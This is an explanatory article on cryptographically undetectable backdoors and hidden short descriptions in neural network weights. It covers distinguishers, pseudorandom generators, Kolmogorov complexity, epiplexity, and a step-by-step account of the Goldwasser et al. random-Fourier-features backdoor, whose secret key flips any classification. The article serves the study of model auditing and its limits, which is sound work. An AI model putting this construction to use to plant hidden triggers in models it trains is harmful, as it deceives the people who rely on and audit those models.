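# Cryptographically hidden structure in neural network weights and undetectable simplicity

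## What it means for structure in weights to be undetectable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets them by repeated small corrections until the network gives good answers on example data. Anyone who has the finished file can read every weight exactly. Even so, cryptography gives reasons to think that the weights can contain a regularity, or have a very short description, that no algorithm will find in a feasible amount of time, even though someone who already knows the secret can quickly show that it is there.

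Most of the proofs in this area concern backdoors, starting with those in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns "approve" or "deny". The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications and read every weight. Suppose the firm has dishonestly built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, secures approval. The firm can sell that change to applicants. The bank's accuracy test will miss the backdoor because genuine applications almost never contain the change.

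The firm's arrangement is a backdoor, a planted feature of a model that lets whoever holds a secret, called the backdoor key, change the model's output on inputs of their choice. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the hidden behaviour. The key can be nearly the same as the trigger, as when the key is a vector that the attacker adds to the input. It can also be quite different, as when the attacker uses a digital signing key to produce a new trigger for each application.

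### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The formal definition has three algorithms, which must all run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n. Train, the honest procedure, takes labelled samples and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1. Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

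The definition so far allows backdoors that are easy to spot. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. Therefore, if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, since otherwise measuring their accuracy would expose the tampering.

Whether structure is undetectable depends heavily on what the auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor gets the full architecture and all the weights. Both terms describe the auditor's powers, not the attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of access, in which the auditor learns only averages over the data, such as the error rate. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can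 Hide Invisible Doors* links each of the two main kinds to a reason for outsourcing training. A company without machine-learning staff hands over its data and tests the model it gets back, which requires only black-box access. A company that knows exactly which architecture and training procedure it wants, but lacks the computing power, will use white-box access to inspect the model.

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because an auditor who has the weights can also run the network. The converse is false. If an attacker adds a signature-checking module to an ordinary classifier, no efficient series of queries will reveal it, but inspecting the network's structure might. Even an auditor who spots the module, and so knows the model has a backdoor, cannot efficiently find an input that triggers it.

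### What an advantage of 0.01 is worth

A distinguisher is an algorithm that tries to tell which of two distributions a sample came from. Here the sample is a model. Let a be the probability that the distinguisher flags a backdoored model, and b the probability that it flags an honest one. Its advantage is |a − b|. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity as a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether the distinguisher receives an honest or a backdoored model, and the advantage is |2·Pr(correct) − 1|. The two definitions agree because the distinguisher is right with probability (a + 1 − b)/2. An advantage of 0 means it does no better than random guessing, and an advantage of 1 means it separates the two kinds of model with certainty.

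Suppose a test flags 50 of every 100 honest models and 51 of every 100 backdoored ones, which is an advantage of 0.01. The auditor will be right 50.5 per cent of the time in the guessing game. If the auditor initially believed that one model in 100 had a backdoor, a flag raises that estimate to about 1.02 in 100.

An auditor can accumulate evidence over many models if they all come from the same source and each has fresh randomness. The number of models needed grows as one over the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states this classical fact. Telling 50 per cent from 51 per cent takes something like 10,000 models, and the bank has only one.

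A test that never flags a model without a backdoor, but flags one backdoored model in 100, also has an advantage of 0.01. Any flag is conclusive, so testing around a hundred models might be enough to catch a supplier that backdoors them. But any particular backdoored model still passes 99 times out of 100.

Cryptographers usually demand much less than 0.01. They call an advantage negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 100 it is already about 10⁻³⁰. An advantage of 1/√n vanishes, meaning that it tends to zero, but too slowly to be negligible. At n = 10,000 it is still 0.01. An auditor with polynomially many samples can amplify an advantage of 1/√n to near certainty, whereas a negligible advantage stays negligible. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, in the standard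 sense that Goldwasser and colleagues use, if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage vanish.

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test could achieve with unlimited computing time. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if this distance is tiny. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires only that the distance approach zero as the network grows. In the paper's construction, the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers. A quick test that adds up the squares of that layer's weights has an advantage of order √(m/n), which is roughly 0.01 when m/n = 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors. No test, however slow, improves on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

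The statistical guarantee and the 2022 definition do not imply each other. The statistical guarantee is stronger in that it holds even against an auditor with unlimited time, to whom a backdoor that meets the 2022 definition may be obvious. But √(m/n) is not negligible, so this construction does not meet the 2022 definition. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) at times describes weights as "statistically indistinguishable" from honest ones, although the theorem it implements guarantees only computational indistinguishability.

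### Undetectable compared with what, and for whom

Each of these guarantees compares a tampered model with an honest distribution, the distribution of weights that an untampered training procedure would produce. Whether tampering is detectable can therefore depend on which honest distribution is used. If the bank supplies the random numbers for training, and training is otherwise deterministic, the honest distribution contains only one network. The bank could then expose any tampering by rerunning the procedure, but this would take as much computation as the training it wanted to outsource. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on the firm being free to choose the random numbers. The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing those numbers, so a proof that it ran the right algorithm would help the bank only if the proof also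 covered them.

The honest distribution is known exactly for networks whose first layer is random by design, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training of a large image classifier produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore construct a reference for pretrained networks. They take one clean trained model, add a calibrated amount of random noise to some of its weights, and prove, under an assumption about how confidently the model classifies, that the noisy version gives the same label as the original on every input. Their backdoored model is hard to distinguish from this noisy one. They argue that using this reference does not weaken the result, because a sound backdoor detector has to pass the noisy model, which is clean, and so will also pass the backdoored one.

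That argument holds for a detector that tries to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It does not cover an auditor who rejects any file that departs from what the agreed training pipeline would produce. The theorem does not rule out that such an auditor might notice the added noise and reject both models.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the 2022 definition to networks containing obfuscated circuits, which are scrambled to hide how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in this setting even the honest models must contain such circuits. A bank that expected an ordinary network would therefore have reason to suspect one with obfuscated circuits before running any test.

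Undetectability also depends on limits to the auditor's computing time. With unlimited time, an auditor could try candidate keys one after another, and for many constructions this would work. The theorems are also asymptotic, so they describe what happens as n grows and do not guarantee undetectability at any particular network size. Collins and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, which used at most 128 input dimensions, a number they chose for convenience and did not check against any known hardness threshold.

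### Hardness assumptions and proofs by reduction

A hardness assumption is a conjecture that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. People believe it because many capable researchers have attacked the problem and failed. Goldwasser and colleagues assume for their main white-box result that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. One problem is to decide whether the shortest step between grid points is below a given length or above a much larger one; the other is to find a full set of short, independent steps. Assumptions like these underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so an algorithm that refuted them would have consequences far beyond machine learning.

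The black-box backdoor construction requires only the more general assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography requires at least that they exist.

A proof by reduction shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve the supposedly hard problem. The white-box case is a short example. Its networks have a first layer of random vectors that stay fixed while the output layer is trained. Train draws those vectors from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, while Backdoor draws them from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has faint stripes along one secret direction.

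Suppose that some efficient algorithm D could tell the two kinds of network apart. An analyst who has a batch of vectors, and doesn't know whether they are plain or striped, could install them as a first layer, train the output layer in the usual way and run D on the result. The network would have exactly the distribution that Train produces if the vectors were plain, and exactly the one that Backdoor produces if they were striped. D would therefore distinguish striped from plain vectors with the same advantage it has on networks. Earlier work in lattice cryptography showed that an efficient way to do this would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems, so D cannot exist if those problems are hard for quantum computers.

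A claim of undetectability covers every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented yet, so testing alone cannot establish it. Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors against their backdoored image classifiers and measured a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing right 56 per cent of the time. Collins and colleagues applied six standard tests to their models, three to the weights and three to the behaviour, and found no significant difference from clean models. Such tests are useful for checking whether a construction leaves obvious traces at practical sizes, but they are weak evidence that detection is hard, since another test might succeed. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that undetectability still rests on the conjecture.

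### Short descriptions and planted patterns

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A file with the first million digits of π looks patternless, but its Kolmogorov complexity is small because a few lines of code can print it. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, partly because a short program may run for an extremely long time before it prints anything. The time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within a set limit. A more practical measure is description length, the number of bits a particular code uses to encode the weights, or the function they compute, so that they can be rebuilt. The length of any known encoding, plus the length of its decoder, is an upper bound on the complexity. Failing to find a shorter encoding does not prove that none exists. Undetectable simplicity means that a short description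 exists, but no efficient algorithm can find it, or even show that it exists, from the weights alone.

A network can contain a planted pattern and still have no short description. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units has ten million weights in its first layer. The striped distribution constrains one combination of each unit's 1,000 weights and leaves 999 independent directions as random as before, so someone who knew the key could shorten the description of that layer only slightly. The backdoored network is therefore about as complex, measured by description length, as one without a backdoor. The white-box theorem of 2022 does not show that a whole list of weights can be secretly simple.

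A network's function can have a short description even when its weights do not. For example, a loan classifier can have an output layer fixed so that it always denies, and ten million first-layer weights chosen by coin tosses. Two words, "always deny", describe the function, but the first-layer weights at 16 bits each take about 160 million bits, and no code will shorten them appreciably. If the weights and architecture do have a short description, however, so does the function, because one can rebuild the network from that description and run it.

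The weights themselves have a short description only if a short program can generate all of them from a short input. For example, a program might expand a 256-bit seed into all ten million weights, and the program and seed together could fit in a few thousand bits. If the program is a pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits.

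## Why an efficient compressor cannot see a short description

A compressor turns a file into a code from which a matching decompressor can rebuild the file exactly. If a secure pseudorandom generator expanded a network's weights from a short seed, every fast compressor will return a code about as long as the original weights file, so running one on the weights won't reveal their hidden simplicity.

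### Few strings have short codes

A compressor shortens an N-bit file by at least k bits if the file's code has at most N − k bits. There is one code of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, for a total of 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 codes that are short enough. Two different files cannot share a code, because the decompressor could rebuild only one of them from it. Since there are 2ᴺ files, the compressor shortens fewer than a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of them by at least k bits. With N = 3 and k = 2, for example, the only short enough codes are the empty one, 0 and 1, so at most three of the eight files can have one. At k = 10 the fraction is below one in 512. This bound holds for every compressor, however slow or ingenious, and it implies that the average saving on a random file is less than two bits.

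Suppose an efficient compressor shortens a generator's output by at least k bits with probability p. It can be used to distinguish the generator's output from random strings by compressing each string and labeling it "generator" if the code is at least k bits shorter. This test labels a truly random string "generator" with probability below 2¹⁻ᵏ, so its advantage is more than p − 2¹⁻ᵏ. By definition, no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom generator, so p can exceed 2¹⁻ᵏ by at most a negligible amount. For example, a compressor that saved 20 bits on one output in 100 would break the generator, because its advantage would be almost exactly 0.01.

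The compressor fails even if it has the generator's complete source code built in, because the seed is still secret. Allowing decompression to take centuries would not help either, because the test never runs the decompressor.

### A billion weights from a 256-bit seed

Suppose a supplier delivers a network with a billion 16-bit weights, which is a file of 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. The supplier made it by drawing a random 256-bit seed and expanding it with a generator. If the generator's program and the seed together take 5,000 bits, they form a description about three million times shorter than the file.

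A fast compressor will give a length of about 16 billion bits. Its chance of saving 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹ plus the negligible advantage an efficient test has in telling the generator's output from random bits. An auditor who used this length to estimate complexity would overestimate it by a factor of three million, and a better compressor would not correct the error unless it broke the generator.

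Weights usually follow something like a bell curve rather than a uniform distribution over all 16-bit patterns, so a compressor can shorten them somewhat. But it will save about the same amount whether the supplier sampled the bell curve with true random bits or with bits from a generator. An efficient program can compute the compressed length, so if that length tended to differ between the two cases, it would be a distinguisher.

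Weights of this kind are common. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning library JAX generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key. A network that JAX has initialised but not yet trained therefore has a very short description. Whether that description is hard to find depends on the seed. Many people use 0 or 42, and an auditor who suspected this could try the small integers.

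### Hard to find, quick to check

If the supplier reveals the seed, the auditor can run the generator and compare its output with the file. Generating two gigabytes takes seconds, and the first 512 bits are enough to rule out practically every wrong seed. Without the seed, the auditor has 2²⁵⁶ candidates to search, or about 10⁷⁷. At a trillion candidates a second, the search would take more than 10⁵⁷ years.

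Bogdanov and Rosen point out in *Pseudorandom Functions* that finding a key that fits the observed data is an NP search problem, meaning that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. If P equalled NP, every such problem would also have an efficient algorithm, so the auditor could find the seed and the hiding would fail.

A seed is a certificate that the weights are simple. Nobody can offer a comparable certificate that weights are complex. Finzi and colleagues recall a theorem of Gregory Chaitin: for any given formal system of mathematics there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove, of any specific string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. Nearly all long strings do exceed it. L is often no more than a few thousand, which is about the length of the seed and program in the example. So even an auditor with unlimited time may be unable to prove that a two-gigabyte file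 has no description of that size. (With a limit on running time such proofs become possible in principle, by trying every short program, but there are far too many programs to try.)

### Generators that fail

The argument needs a generator that resists every efficient test, and many popular ones do not. The Mersenne Twister, long the default in several programming languages, passes many statistical tests and is fine for simulations. But each bit it outputs is a sum, modulo 2, of bits from an internal state of 19,937 bits, so anyone with 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can recover the state by solving linear equations. A compressor that did this could replace two gigabytes of raw Mersenne Twister output with about 2.5 kilobytes and a short program. An ordinary zip program would save nothing, because it looks for repeated stretches and the output has none long enough to save space.

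The output of a weak pseudorandom generator can still go unrecognised for a long time. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, along with the 20-byte seeds that fixed some of their parameters. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke about getting a raise. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, showed that the seeds were the output of drand48, a standard but cryptographically weak generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports reimplementing the procedure to check it.

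The clock readings date from 1997 and 1998. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so the search was small for anyone who guessed the right generator, but nobody published that guess for more than two decades. When many clever people fail to find a pattern, their failure is therefore weak evidence that finding it is computationally hard.

Ciphers such as AES, the most widely used, have much stronger support because cryptographers have spent decades attacking them directly. That support can still change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires, though the attack does not affect any system in use.

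### Liu and Pass's equivalence

The seed example shows that one-way functions are enough for undetectable simplicity, because any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that, for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with constant ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. Here Kᵗ(x) is the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of an n-bit string x, with a limit of t(n) steps. Mildly hard on average means that there is some polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

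To get from hardness to a one-way function, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output. Someone who could invert this function could find a shortest program for a string z by using the inverter to look for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on until it finds one.

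We still need to show that the inverter works on most random strings, because it is only guaranteed to work on typical outputs of the function, which are not uniformly random. Every n-bit string has a program at most a constant number of bits longer than itself, so the function prints each string with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ/(cn) for some constant c. An inverter that failed on many random strings would therefore also fail noticeably often on the function's outputs. So if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could find the exact time-bounded complexity of nearly every random string, and a shortest program for it, at infinitely many lengths.

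In the other direction, an algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly on every string would break any generator that runs within the time limit, because the generator's outputs always have low complexity and random strings almost always have high complexity. But an algorithm that is right on most strings might still be wrong on all of the generator's outputs. A generator that stretches 256 bits into 16 billion bits can produce such a tiny share of all strings of that length that these errors would hardly affect the algorithm's success rate.

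Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only on the order of log n bits to its seed and loses only about that much of the seed's randomness. The generator has to behave this way only on a suitable subset of its seeds. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that a mostly correct algorithm must be right on many of them, and so would break the generator.

This direction also rules out good approximations. For a random string of a million bits, an estimated description length of one million bits is off by more than about 20 bits only roughly one time in a million. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm slightly better than this trivial estimate would break one-way functions. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) treats the theorem as a limit on how much an efficient procedure can recover about a string's description length from the string alone.

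The theorem is about uniformly random strings, but trained weights are not uniformly random. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists later results that connect one-way functions to approximating Kolmogorov complexity on samplable distributions, which are those an efficient program can sample from. A training run is such a program. But an equivalence of this kind implies only that, if one-way functions exist, the approximation is hard on some samplable distribution, which may not be the one that ordinary training produces.

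### Functions whose outputs look random

An auditor who runs the network on many inputs and compresses the outputs, instead of the weights, fails for a similar reason. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute for anyone who has its secret key. To anyone who can only choose inputs and see outputs, it is computationally indistinguishable from a function whose every value came from fresh coin tosses.

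Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build a pseudorandom function. The usual description starts from a generator G that doubles the length of its seed s. The two halves of its output are called G₀(s) and G₁(s). The function's value on the input 010 is G₀(G₁(G₀(s))), with one application of G₀ or G₁ for each bit. Each input traces a path down a binary tree, and the function's value is the leaf at the end. With 30-bit inputs the tree has about a billion leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 30 runs of G.

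The security proof replaces the tree's contents with random strings, one level at a time. The two halves of G's output look like independent random strings, so each can act as a fresh seed for the level below. A distinguisher that could tell the tree from a table of random bits would have to detect at least one of these replacements, and that would break G.

Lempel–Ziv compressors, which are used to make zip files, replace repeated stretches of data with pointers to earlier copies. One can score the complexity of a yes/no classifier by listing its answers in a fixed order of inputs and counting the new stretches the compressor records. If the classifier returns the first bit of a pseudorandom function, its score will be about the same as a random table's, even though a few thousand bits describe the whole function. A low score is therefore good evidence that a function is simple, but a function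 with a high score may still have a description as short as a key and a short program.

The objection does not apply to very small tables, because a key can be a hidden short description of a table only if the table is longer than the key. A classifier with seven yes/no inputs has only 128 possible inputs, so its complete table of answers is shorter than a 256-bit key.

Neural networks can compute pseudorandom functions. Bogdanov and Rosen describe such functions, based on standard assumptions, that fit in polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates with a constant number of layers. A threshold gate is in effect a neuron that outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff. A single such neuron is not enough, because an efficient algorithm can learn its behaviour from random examples.

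That learning algorithm illustrates a general rule that anyone who can predict a function's value on a new input better than chance can distinguish the function from a random one. Nobody can therefore efficiently learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Bogdanov and Rosen note that a number of random examples proportional to the length of the key is enough, in principle, to identify the function, but there is no efficient way to use them.

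All of this assumes that the auditor cannot see the key. If a network stores its key openly in the weights, someone with white-box access can read it, so hiding the key there requires obfuscation.

*Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1999) uses pseudorandomness to explain why it is so hard to prove that particular functions need large circuits. Most known proofs of this kind identify a property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich call such a property natural if a non-negligible share of all functions has it and a program can check it in time polynomial in the length of the function's full table. They show that a natural property would break pseudorandom generators. The argument needs generators stronger than usual, because reading the full table already takes time exponential in the number of inputs. If these stronger generators exist, no efficient measure can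 give high scores to most random functions and low scores to every function with a small circuit.

Efficient measures can distinguish some weaker kinds of circuit from random functions. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a test for sufficiently small circuits of AND and OR gates with a constant number of layers. The test picks two inputs that differ in one bit and checks whether the outputs agree. The outputs agree half the time for a random function and noticeably more often for these circuits.

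### Recognisable but incompressible

A working compressor can be used as a distinguisher, but there is no obvious way to turn a distinguisher into a compressor. *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) studies this gap using two measures of apparent randomness. A distribution has HILL entropy of at least m bits if it is computationally indistinguishable from some distribution with at least m bits of real randomness, meaning that no outcome has probability above 2⁻ᵐ. This is what cryptographers usually mean by pseudoentropy. A distribution has Yao entropy of at least m bits if no efficient compressor and decompressor can encode its samples in fewer than m bits. High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy, by essentially the counting argument above. Whether the converse holds in general was an open question in 2007.

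Hsiao and colleagues show that, when everyone shares a public random string, a file can be impossible to compress efficiently even though an efficient test can tell it apart from high-entropy data. Their example is a file in two parts. The first is the output of a generator with an n-bit seed. The second is a zero-knowledge proof that the first part came from the generator. Anyone can check this proof, but it reveals nothing else about the seed.

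Anyone can recognise such a file by checking the proof. For nearly every public string, at most 2³ⁿ files pass, since there are 2ⁿ seeds and at most 2²ⁿ acceptable proofs for each. The HILL entropy is therefore below 3n + 1 bits. Yet no efficient compressor can shorten the file to less than the length of the generator's output, which may be far more than 3n. This is because a simulator can produce a truly random string, a fake proof and a fake public string that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. A compressor that worked on real files would also have to work on simulated ones, which is impossible by the counting argument. The result assumes that it is hard to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo a product of two large secret primes.

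In the example of the billion weights, the supplier could in principle attach a proof of this kind. The bank would then know that its two-gigabyte file had a description of a few thousand bits, so the simplicity of the weights would be detectable even though no efficient compressor could shorten the file.

### Epiplexity

If an observer cannot find the seed, it may be more useful to measure how much structure that observer could find. Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure, called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). They consider programs P that assign a probability to every possible value of the data X within a time limit T. Each program gives a two-part code consisting of the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and the data encoded with the program's probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. They pick the program that minimises the expected total length. The length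 of that program is the epiplexity, and the expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy.

Coin tosses have maximal entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the program that assigns every string the same probability is very short. A strictly alternating string of 0s and 1s has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator, like coin tosses, has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. For n bits of output and a polynomial time limit, the entropy is more than n − 2 − nδ and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nδ, where δ is the best advantage any efficient test has in distinguishing the output from random bits. The ordinary time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the same output, however, is at most the length of the seed plus a constant.

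They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on data. The simpler method adds up how far the loss (the network's prediction error, in bits) is above its final value throughout training. This sum is small if the loss never falls, because the network has learned nothing, or if it falls at once, because there was little to learn. This method is partly heuristic, and a more rigorous one encodes a student network's training on samples from a teacher network, which takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well on the datasets they tried.

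In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells holding 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify one. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, and the estimate was maximal entropy with no epiplexity, even though rule 30 takes no more bits to write down than the others. This result fits the theorem but is weaker evidence, because the structure in rule 30's output is only conjectured to be hard to detect and the experiment tested only one family of learners.

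Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data, and applying it to a weight file takes care. Their theorem treats the seed as random, so the best program has to be fixed before anyone draws the seed. For a particular file with a known seed, the best program includes the seed. In the example of the billion weights, the entropy then falls from 16 billion bits to zero, and the epiplexity is at most 5,000 bits, the combined length of the seed and program. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated market data, whose epiplexity can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

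## A periodic pattern hidden in random features

A pseudorandom generator can hide a short description of a whole weight file, but knowing the seed doesn't give anyone control over the network's output. The white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues hides only one direction, along which every first-layer weight vector follows the same periodic pattern, but anyone who knows that direction can reverse almost any classification.

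### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Given an input x of n numbers, each unit computes a feature

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of g and x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each entry of the weight vector g is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the phase b is uniform between 0 and 1. Each unit has its own g and b, which stay fixed while training sets only the unit's output weight w. The classifier returns the sign of the score, which is the sum of w·φ(x) over all units.

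Since only the output layer is trained, any method for training a linear classifier can be used, including those designed to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. The backdoor still works with these methods because it is in the layer they don't change.

### Gaussian pancakes

The pattern comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). Fix a secret vector s of length 1 in d dimensions. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector y and the number

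z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where e is bell-curve noise with a small standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish such samples from pairs in which z is a uniform random number unrelated to y. If z kept its integer part and had no noise, d samples would give d linear equations, and anyone could solve them for s. The hardness proof requires γ to be at least 2√d and γ/β to be at most polynomial in d, so the noise cannot be too small.

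Now keep only the vectors y whose z is very close to ½. They lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction perpendicular to s they still follow an ordinary bell curve. Along s, the density at position t is proportional to

e^(−t²/2) · Σₖ exp(−(k + ½ − γt)² / 2β²),

summed over all integers k. This is a bell curve multiplied by a comb of narrow spikes about 1/γ apart.

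The backdoor key is the vector ω = γs. Except with negligible probability, every weight vector g in the backdoored network has an inner product ⟨g, ω⟩ within a small tolerance τ of a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −3.5. To keep the trigger small, Goldwasser and colleagues place the d entries of ω at random positions among the n inputs and put zeros everywhere else. The weights at the other positions are ordinary Gaussian numbers.

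### Why adding the key flips the sign

The trigger for any input x is x + ω. For one hidden unit, let θ = 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b), so that φ(x) = cos θ. Write ⟨g, ω⟩ = k + ½ + η, where k is an integer and |η| ≤ τ.

1. By definition, φ(x + ω) = cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)).
2. Since ⟨g, x + ω⟩ = ⟨g, x⟩ + ⟨g, ω⟩, this equals cos(θ + 2π⟨g, ω⟩).
3. Substituting for ⟨g, ω⟩ gives cos(θ + 2πk + π + 2πη).
4. The term 2πk is a whole number of turns, so it drops out and leaves cos(θ + π + 2πη).
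5. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, which gives −cos(θ + 2πη).
6. A cosine never changes by more than its angle does, so φ(x + ω) equals −φ(x) to within 2πτ.

Every feature changes sign, and so does the score, apart from the accumulated errors. If the squares of the output weights add up to 1, those errors total at most 2πτ√m. The classification therefore flips whenever the original score is larger than this bound in absolute value.

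Suppose d = 4 and ω = (2, 2, −2, 2), which has length 4 = 2√d, and a unit's weights at those four positions are 0.62, −0.38, −0.911 and −0.4. Then ⟨g, ω⟩ = 1.24 − 0.76 + 1.822 − 0.8 = 1.502, which is 0.002 away from 1.5. If ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.9 for some input x, the feature is cos(2π × 0.9) = 0.809. Adding ω to x raises 0.9 to 2.402, and the feature becomes −0.816.

In an honest network, ⟨g, ω⟩ would follow a bell curve with standard deviation 4. Its fractional part would be almost uniform, so adding ω would shift the phase of each cosine by an unrelated angle, scrambling the features instead of reversing them.

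### The theorem and the size of the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.3) that this construction is a white-box undetectable backdoor for any data distribution and any whole number c. The trigger changes at most n^(1/c) of the n input coordinates, and the change has Euclidean length 2n^(1/(2c)). The theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard and that every valid input's score exceeds some fixed inverse power of m in absolute value, so that the accumulated errors cannot prevent the flip.

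For a network with 10,000 inputs, c = 2 gives a trigger that changes 100 inputs and has length 20. With c = 4, the trigger changes only 10 inputs and has length about 6.3. But security rests on a lattice problem with one dimension for each input the trigger changes, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy to solve. At any fixed network size, a smaller trigger therefore has a weaker security guarantee, even though every choice of c is secure in the limit of large networks.

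### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

By the earlier reduction, anyone with a detector for these backdoored networks can use it to recognise sparse pancakes. The rest of the proof turns that ability into an algorithm for lattice problems.

Suppose an analyst has d-dimensional vectors that are either Gaussian or pancakes whose secret direction is spread over all d entries. The analyst picks d of n positions at random, places every vector's entries in those positions, and fills the rest with fresh Gaussian numbers. Gaussian vectors become longer Gaussian vectors, and pancakes become sparse pancakes, so running the detector on the longer vectors reveals which kind the analyst started with.

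To solve CLWE, the analyst takes the samples (y, z), keeps those with z near ½, and looks at their vectors y. If z is independent of y, the selection doesn't change the distribution of y, so the vectors are Gaussian. If the samples came from CLWE, the vectors follow the Gaussian pancakes distribution.

The last step is the main theorem of *Continuous LWE*, which converts any efficient CLWE solver into an efficient quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in every lattice, to within a factor of roughly d/β. The algorithm alternates between a classical operation that uses the CLWE solver to find the lattice point nearest to a given target, and a quantum operation that uses this ability to draw lattice points from a narrower bell curve around the origin. After enough rounds, the points it draws are short vectors.

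*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors, the whole-number version that underlies much post-quantum encryption. The reduction needs no quantum computer, and the paper also proves hardness for sparse secrets.

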